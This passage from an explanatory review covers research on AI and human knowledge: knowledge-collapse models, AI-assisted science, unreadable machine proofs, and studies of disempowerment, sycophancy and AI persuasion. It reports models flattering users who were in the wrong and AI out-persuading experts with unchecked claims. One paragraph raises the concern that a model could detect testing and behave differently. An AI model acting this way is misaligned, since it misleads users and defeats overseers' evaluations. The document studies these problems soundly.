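That calculation holds AI's own contribution fixed while its advice improves. A system that gets better at advising doctors may also get better at medical research. If the contribution tripled to 15 units while a increased from 0.75 to 1, knowledge would settle at 75, so better AI would raise it. Kallel and El Louadi therefore consider measuring how fast AI adds to general knowledge as urgent as measuring how effort responds. They also note that AI can help people share what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar include a similar effect, in which better AI improves the pooling of knowledge. In their model, general knowledge still vanishes as accuracy increases without limit, unless pooling improves fast enough.

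The trap also depends on how effort turns into general knowledge. If the first hour of learning contributes the most, a community can maintain much of its general knowledge even when each person makes little effort. For example, when contributions grow only with the square root of effort, the critical elasticity doubles from 4 to 8.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model belongs to a single generation and learns only for private gain, whereas real communities include older people who spend their time passing on what they know. She cites anthropological research showing that in every population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still economically productive. Retired surgeons and senior engineers play a similar role in their professions. AI doesn't discourage these people, because they don't do this work to get the kind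 of advice AI gives. Robbins argues that even a few of them would remove the zero-knowledge outcome, just as a steady flow of knowledge from AI does.

Her argument holds only if older experts contribute as much when general knowledge is scarce as when it is plentiful. If they add 5 units a period in the simplified example, knowledge settles at 50 when a is 0.75. If they instead add 5% of existing knowledge, it shrinks by 5% a period rather than 10% and still approaches zero. The older experts must also eventually be replaced, and never-skilling would leave their successors with little to pass on.

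### Whether to limit the accuracy of AI advice

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a policy of "garbling", or deliberately adding random errors to AI's personalised advice. A regulator first suppresses the advice completely so that people learn for themselves and rebuild general knowledge, then allows advice up to the accuracy that maximises long-run welfare. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, describes this as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap. A community with plenty of general knowledge can skip the moratorium. The policy cannot save a community whose general knowledge has fallen below the tipping point that exists even without AI.

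The case for the moratorium relies on an unusual measure of welfare, the average over an infinite future. No finite period affects that average, so the calculation would ignore patients who received worse treatment during a ten-year moratorium. Most people would want to count them, especially when the moratorium's benefit depends on constants that nobody has measured.

The cap would also be hard to set. Under the formulas, when effort responds strongly enough for a trap to exist and the community is very large, the best accuracy is between 80% and 100% of the accuracy that causes collapse. A cap set 25% too high would therefore allow collapse.

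Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could enforce a cap on accuracy. A company that made its product worse would lose customers to rivals, and a country that restrained its companies would face the same problem. Accuracy also has many dimensions, so regulators would struggle to define a limit or check compliance across borders. Kallel and El Louadi see more hope in rules for particular professions, some of which already restrict how people may give advice, and in warnings like those on medicines. Robbins compares garbling to spoiling food so that children will learn to forage. He would rather pay senior practitioners to find errors in AI output and correct the standards and training data behind it.

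Tools that withhold the answer, as GPT Tutor did, may be a better way to preserve effort than tools that give a wrong one, because nobody has to act on bad advice. Such tools would be hard to make compulsory, since people who want an answer can get it from another supplier.

Acemoglu and colleagues, like critics of their model, favour better sharing of human knowledge through public forums, professional networks and open archives. In their model, sharing raises welfare at every level of AI accuracy because it gives people more to build on, which makes learning more worthwhile. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that markets won't provide enough sharing, since they reward private predictions more than checking and explaining. He wants public institutions that reward verification. But Acemoglu and colleagues find that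 the AI accuracy a large community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of its capacity to share. To withstand twice the accuracy, a community of a thousand people who share what they learn would have to grow to a million. Better sharing can delay a collapse of knowledge, but by itself it probably can't keep up with rapid improvements in AI.

### One central AI system or many local ones

AI can do some of the sharing by combining many people's beliefs into one answer. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines when this brings a population closer to the truth. In its model, each person starts with one piece of evidence about a fact, then repeatedly adjusts her opinion towards those of the people she listens to. Everyone eventually agrees, ideally on the simple average of all the evidence.

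Segregation distorts the result even without AI. Suppose a majority is twice the size of a minority, so its evidence should count for two thirds of the final opinion. If people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, the formulas give the majority's evidence a weight of about 78%. This happens because members of the majority hear from the minority much less often than members of the minority hear from the majority.

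Now add an AI system that learns from everyone's opinions and gives everyone its answer. Each new answer is

ρ × (its previous answer) + (1 − ρ) × (a weighted average of current opinions)

so a low ρ means fast updating. The opinions already overcount the majority, and they also reflect the AI's earlier answers. A system that updates quickly feeds these distortions back to people before much independent evidence can correct them.

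Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI is updated faster than a critical speed, virtually no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of segregation and reliance they consider. Below that speed, some choices do. When people rely only lightly on the AI, giving the minority extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation, but it does harm at low levels, where it overcorrects, and at high ones.

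A designer who knew exactly who listened to whom could still choose weights that helped, even with fast updating. The theorem applies to a designer who has to cope with many possible societies, which is more realistic. A bigger limitation is that, in the model, the fact never changes and nobody receives new evidence after the start, so fast updating has no benefits. In reality, an AI system that learned about a new disease a year late would be dangerous. The critical speed also isn't measured in days or months, so it can't show whether a particular company updates its system too often.

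In this model, local AI systems bring people closer to the truth on every topic than having no AI does. Each one learns about a single topic from the group with first-hand evidence, such as a local health service or the workers in an industry. If one central system replaces them, people end up further from the truth on at least one topic, because the weight it gives each group stays the same across topics. It would need to give most weight to one group to be accurate about health, and to the other to be accurate about industry.

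The local systems' advantage follows largely from the assumptions. They are designed to learn from the right people, while the central system can't give more weight to doctors on medicine or to engineers on bridges. A real central system might learn to do that. The result is still a good reason to preserve specialist sources, because a central system can only give weight to experts who still publish what they know.

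AI may also get worse when developers train it on AI output, which researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) assumes that AI's work gets worse as more people use it. In its model, people work in pairs and share the benefits equally. In one example, human work produces a benefit of 4.5 at a cost of 2, so each person gains 2.5 when nobody uses AI. AI's work is equally good at first and costs only 1.5, so the first person to switch gains 3. People keep switching until half of them use AI. By then, the benefit of AI's work has fallen to 3.5, switching no longer increases a person's gain, and everyone gains 2.25 instead of the original 2.5.

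In tasks like this one, people would do the work even without AI, and the AI deteriorates enough that some of them keep working without it. Baumann and colleagues find that AI always lowers welfare in such tasks. It raises welfare in tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings. Developers could prevent some of the damage by filtering their training data or keeping an older system in service. Neither measure would help against the knowledge collapse described earlier, in which the AI stays accurate but people lose the ability to use its advice.

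### Evidence from shared knowledge sites

The clearest measurements come from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This fall is measured against similar sites and places with restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in such sites is unlikely to explain it. Activity has continued to fall since. Research cited by Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write fewer articles on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

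These findings support only the part of the argument that says people contribute less in public when they can get answers privately from AI. They don't show that programmers as a whole know less. Some of the discussion may have moved to company chats and internal documents, where researchers can't count it. Nor is any shared knowledge lost when a programmer asks ChatGPT a question that Stack Overflow answered years ago. The loss matters when new problems and solutions go unshared, and a count of questions doesn't measure that.

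Other contributions have increased with AI, such as software released on GitHub, which other programmers can often study and reuse. But code doesn't necessarily explain why its author wrote it that way, and Stack Overflow answers are often useful to people with slightly different problems because they include an explanation.

To better measure the effect on shared knowledge, Kallel and El Louadi suggest tracking several public sites alongside data from private channels, and comparing groups that adopted AI at different times. They would separate people who contribute less from those who stop entirely, because they think the second group matters more for a collapse. Their estimate would not be directly comparable to the critical value of 4, because it would measure how public contributions respond to AI, while the critical value refers to how effort responds to its reward.

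Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also expect AI's advice to get worse in fields where general knowledge has declined, and they treat this as the most distinctive test of their theory. It is a better test of model collapse, because their equations hold the accuracy of AI constant. Under those equations, a field could lose most of its general knowledge while the AI's advice remained as accurate as before, and the warning sign would be that people made worse decisions with equally good advice.

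## What AI tools do to science and human understanding

Science is a good place to see whether AI tools add to human knowledge, because producing general knowledge is a scientist's job. "More knowledge" can mean that scientists get more results, that they study a wider range of questions, or that people understand more. An AI system that predicts the shapes of 10,000 proteins gives a biologist 10,000 results, but they all answer the same kind of question, and she may still not know why any of the proteins folds as it does.

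### More papers, closer together

The largest study of how AI tools affect scientific results and the questions scientists study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out mathematics and computer science, where most work on AI methods appears.

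Hao and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to recognise AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's classifications. The model's F1-score, which combines the share of flagged papers that were AI-assisted with the share of AI-assisted papers it found, averaged 0.875 out of 1. It identified 310,957 AI-assisted papers, or 0.75% of the total, but it would miss a paper by a chemist who used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

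Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for the others.

Part of this gap probably reflects who uses AI. The analysis of careers counts a scientist as an adopter after one AI-assisted paper, so prolific scientists are more likely to qualify. Suppose AI had no effect on anyone's output and 0.75% of papers used it purely by chance. A scientist with three papers would have a 2% chance of counting as an adopter, compared with 20% for one with 30 papers, so adopters would still look more productive. Rich laboratories may also publish more and buy new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes selection less likely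 to be the full explanation, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

To measure topic coverage, they used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Papers on similar subjects get similar coordinates. The researchers drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers at random from a field, found their average position c, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

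KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, and KE is the "knowledge extent" of the sample. They did the same with 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI-assisted papers. Their extent was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields.

The paper's abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by this amount, which is more than the measurement can support. Samples of equal size show that AI-assisted papers are closer together in topic than other papers, but not that science as a whole covers a narrower range. That range shrinks only if scientists abandon other topics to do AI-assisted work, which is plausible when that work brings more citations. AI-assisted papers also share a technical vocabulary, which may make their subjects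 look more similar than they are.

AI research seems to cluster around certain topics because more data are available for them. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding were almost unrelated to how much AI research it attracted, while the availability of data mattered a lot. They worry about questions such as the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce.

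Hao and colleagues' other main finding is that AI-assisted research leads to 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by how often papers that cite the same original paper also cite each other. For example, ten papers that cite the same original form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%, and a 22% reduction would leave about seven such pairs. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a "lonely crowd" of researchers who work on the same popular problems without noticing one another, and sometimes duplicate one another's work. But the papers that cite an AI-assisted paper are also spread slightly more widely than those that cite other papers. Some of their authors may have borrowed a method for unrelated purposes and so had little reason to cite each other.

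AI-assisted teams also had fewer junior scientists, averaging 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams. Junior scientists learn to run projects by working on other people's, so if AI is the cause, fewer of them are getting that training, as in a law firm where a model now reads the contracts.

### What language models have changed

None of this is strong evidence about language models in particular. The most common methods in the AI-assisted papers include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which sort or summarise data rather than generate text. Hao and colleagues date the era of generative AI from 2023, so it covers little more than two of the study's 45 years. They found similar patterns in those two years but call that analysis preliminary. The older methods usually need large data sets, which helps explain why their users gather where data are plentiful. A geologist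 can ask a chatbot about a question with hardly any data, so chatbots need not steer researchers towards topics with plentiful data.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied language model use in 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI writing, they asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023, noted how its word choices differed from the originals, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They then compared each author's output before and after the first abstract that showed this pattern with the output of similar authors who had no such abstracts.

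Output rose by 36% in an archive that covers mathematics and physics, 53% in one for biology and 60% in one for the social sciences, law and humanities. The gains were largest for people who probably write in a second language. They ranged from 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

These figures are associations too. In the data, an author appears to adopt AI on the day she submits a paper suspected of AI use, so adoption dates tend to fall in productive periods. The data also end before models could reason at length or search the literature, so the effect today could be larger or of a different kind.

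More papers do not necessarily mean more good ones. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Editors have therefore lost a rough sign of how much care went into a paper, just as they receive more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely more on the reputations of authors and their universities, which would undo some of AI's benefit to researchers who struggle with English.

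Their findings on the range of sources are more encouraging than those of Hao and colleagues. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached the mathematics and physics archive through Bing opened books 26% more often than expected from the trend among Google users. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted AI became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly less famous. This is consistent with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because a scientist can read more widely and still choose a question that has plenty of data.

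### Results that no person worked out

In these studies, AI mostly helps scientists analyse data or write papers, but in mathematics it now produces the results itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, nearly all the results came from giving one AI agent one instruction, though some took several attempts.

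The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

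Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a computer-checkable proof in late November, according to OpenAI's repository. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and concedes that some of the results without such a proof could be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

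Checking the rest by hand would be slow. OpenAI says an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 28 years of work. Some manuscripts may be impossible to check as they stand. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not make sense of OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems.

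The manuscripts also don't show how often the model fails. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. Without them, other mathematicians can't tell which kinds of problems are still hard for AI, and therefore where their own work would be most useful.

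The model may also have widened the range of questions asked. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the answered questions, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

### What a formally checked proof guarantees

The computer-checkable proofs are in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can verify it. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the basic axioms of logic. The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that Lean works entirely differently from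 a language model. It follows fixed rules, so fluent prose does not affect whether it accepts a proof.

A proof that Lean accepts is about as certain as anything in mathematics, but only as a proof of the exact statement in the file. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number, the proof would be trivial and Lean would accept it. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, and that the file contains no extra assumptions.

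Readers of the accompanying paper also need to know whether it contains the same argument as the code. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the proofs are different, anyone who studies the paper is learning an argument that Lean has not checked.

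The most striking case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He developed it with the company's Claude model, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports a large public library of formal mathematics, and the non-profit that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's version of the hypothesis.

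The Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly true, but nobody can yet fully explain why. Alpöge chose the approach to the proof, but says Claude "far outpaced" him and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He released no paper for people to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says one would run to 60,000 pages.

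### True, useful and not understood

Until recently, a mathematician could convince others that a theorem was true only by giving them a proof they could follow, so they usually also learned why it was true. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that Lean, a program that checks proofs, lets mathematicians know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

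The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the machine's output is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and it should give them insight. They acknowledge that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but they think a flawed argument that teaches mathematicians something can do more for mathematics than a perfect one that nobody can read.

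Whatever people call it, such a result can be useful. Mathematicians have proved large parts of number theory on the condition that a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis holds, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says his method proves that version too. If he is right, all those theorems lose their condition at once, without anyone reading the 17 million lines. (The certification reported on 21 November was for the original hypothesis.)

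According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, had spared him several technical difficulties. But the proof had not yet been checked, and he was not sure that anyone understood it. Building on such a proof is risky. The sign error in October invalidated two dependent manuscripts within a day of publication, and much more work would have been lost if other mathematicians had spent a year building on them.

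Defenders of results without understanding can point to medicine, where a treatment that works in careful trials benefits patients whether or not their doctors can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Withholding anaesthetics until somebody had a theory would have been cruel.

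The comparison supports using AI's results, and mathematics is the safer case in one respect, because a checked proof has no exceptions, whereas a drug that helped most people in a trial may still have a rare side effect that the trial missed. But doctors kept trying to find out how their drugs worked, because that knowledge has practical uses. Once researchers knew which enzymes aspirin blocked, they could look for drugs that relieved pain with less damage to the stomach. Patients also want a drug mainly for its effect, whereas most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and wanted a proof largely for the ideas it would contain.

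The lack of understanding could be temporary. Alpöge intends to write up the argument and suspects that most of it is unnecessary, so the code may contain a much shorter proof. AI could help people find and understand it. It is less clear whether enough mathematicians will do this work. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement saying that AI companies harm the field when they treat its open problems as benchmarks. A hard problem gives people a reason to spend years developing new methods, and some of that motivation disappears when AI solves the problem first.

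AI's results also depend on those earlier methods. According to an analysis cited by Toyo Keizai, OpenAI's manuscripts cite Osamu Fujino, a geometer at Kyoto University, more than any other researcher, with 120 citations across 37 manuscripts. If AI discourages future mathematicians like Fujino, later models will have fewer human ideas to build on, unless they can supply their own. In the knowledge-collapse model described earlier, even accurate answers become worthless once nobody understands enough to apply them.

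### Understanding AI itself

Eric Horvitz and Robert West warned in *Science* in June 2026 that the chance to understand AI itself is shrinking. This problem is more urgent than understanding an unreadable proof, because mathematicians can still study the proof in 50 years, while AI models change every few months. If AI takes over the research that produces these models, fewer people each year may know why a given design works.

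No proof checker like Lean exists for the behaviour of a general-purpose AI model. Lean needs an exact statement to check, and nobody knows how to write "this system will not deceive its users" as one. Researchers can test a model on many cases, but a model that can detect that it is being tested could behave differently outside the test. Knowing how the model reaches its decisions would help reveal this, so a lack of understanding that mathematicians can tolerate for a while is dangerous in AI.

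People may be able to learn from a system that outperforms all of them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves improved significantly after programs began to beat the best humans in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became better. Because the study compares different periods, it can't show whether players improved by learning from AI or because of other changes.

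In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether chess players could learn new ideas from an AI, rather than just memorise its usual openings. They searched inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, for ideas that did not appear in human games. They kept only those that another AI could learn from examples. Then they gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these ideas, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice could explain part of the gain. Still, the new positions were different from the ones the players had studied, so they could not simply repeat AlphaZero's moves.

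Board games are unusually good for this kind of learning. A Go player can try her own move, see at once how the program rates it, and try another, and people generally learn well through this kind of trial and correction. A mathematician reading a 17-million-line proof gets no comparable feedback. Players also have a strong reason to learn, because tournaments forbid them to use the program during a game. Mathematicians face no such rule, and a young researcher who spends a year making sense of a machine's proof may lose a job to somebody who spent that year publishing 20 more such proofs.

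## How AI advice affects beliefs, values and choices

A Go program can rank two moves because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but personal decisions have no agreed score. Suppose a junior analyst lives near her father, who is ill, and is offered a job in another city with better pay but longer hours. She asks a chat model whether to accept. The right answer depends partly on facts about the job, but also on how much she cares about her career and about being near her father.

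Advice can leave her better able to decide. The model might suggest that she ask to work remotely for six months, correct her belief that she would lose her pension, or ask what she would most regret missing. Each of these supports her autonomy, because she still forms her own view and has more to base it on.

Advice can also distort her beliefs, values and choices. She tells the model she suspects her boss of holding her back, and it confirms this with only her side of the story. It tells her that ambitious people shouldn't plan their lives around their parents. Then it writes a resignation letter that is colder than she feels, and she sends it unchanged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls these effects reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false,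 or her value judgments or actions don't fit her own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no more disempowered by this definition.

### How often Claude conversations carry the risk

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed those where the risk hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. A user who asks "should I send this now?" but keeps control of the decision would count as mild. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

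| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the model | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but they can still mean many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. The number of people involved would be smaller, because someone with a delusion may start several conversations a day.

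The rates measure the potential for harm. A doctor, for example, could easily disempower a patient, because she controls the prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness, but a good doctor doesn't. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of action distortion in about 1 in 5,600, but none of distorted value judgments. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

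The rates are less certain than they look. Opus gave the same rating as a human labeller 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But that check covered only 50 conversations, and the researchers had deliberately included extra severe ones, so it can't show how often Opus wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. If Opus made that mistake in one in 200 of the 110,233 conversations it rated, errors would account for nearly half of the roughly 1,150 conversations behind the 1 in 1,300 figure. Haiku also made errors that would lower the rates. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential for distortion.

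Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product with its own models. Outsiders also can't read the conversations to check the results. But Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the classifier, so other companies could run the same test on their own chatbots.

The risk is much higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Software accounts for about 40% of Claude conversations, which keeps the overall rate down. In the relationship conversations, people asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative, or asked it to write a text message with emojis and instructions on when to send it. Anthropic stresses that these users were not passive victims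 of manipulation, since they asked for the verdicts and scripts that Claude gave them.

Users can rate their conversations on Claude.ai, and conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still tended to rate their conversations favorably.

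Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the mix of people who rate may have changed. For example, as models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, which suggests that the models were at most part of the cause.

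### Why people get the answer they want

The most common route to reality distortion in the Claude study was sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The models had good reason for caution because the writers were telling their own side of the story, although a forum vote doesn't settle who was morally wrong.

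In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to affirm what they had done or to avoid doing so. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the other model, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The experiment measured people's intentions, so some may have apologised anyway. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and also finds that a single conversation can reduce people's willingness to make amends.

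The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. The analyst might reduce it by asking the model to argue her boss's side before she asks for its opinion of him.

Companies that train models to earn high ratings may teach them to flatter. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give high-scoring ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the replies in general. This kind of training may not make the problem worse, but it doesn't reliably correct it.

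People often act on advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the model's advice. For high-stakes advice, the figure was still above 60%. However, 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, so some of the advice people followed may have been as minor as trying a new recipe. Getting advice on personal problems did not improve well-being in a lasting way compared with talking about hobbies.

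### AI against expert persuaders

Those participants had asked for advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of AI to change people's minds. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

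The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
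| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It may have helped them slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance. The AI normally sent 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

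In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but people may talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects accumulate. The participants were also paid to sit through a long exchange with a stranger, which most voters would leave early.

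### When a true argument reduces autonomy

Persuasion can be compatible with autonomy. If the analyst learns from the model that the shipping company dismissed a fifth of its staff last year, and she turns down the job for that reason, true information has helped her act on her own values. But a persuader can also mislead her using only true statements, by giving her a dozen facts in favour of the job and leaving out the dismissals.

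In the experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. Someone who came to believe something true might therefore have believed a falsehood just as easily if the partner had been dishonest.

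People can't check most of what they know, so they rely on sources that have some reason to be accurate. A child can't check most of what a textbook says, but few people think textbooks destroy autonomy. Textbooks have editors and reviewers who look for mistakes. A model instructed to win an argument may have no similar safeguard, and a reader who doesn't know about the instructions can't allow for them.

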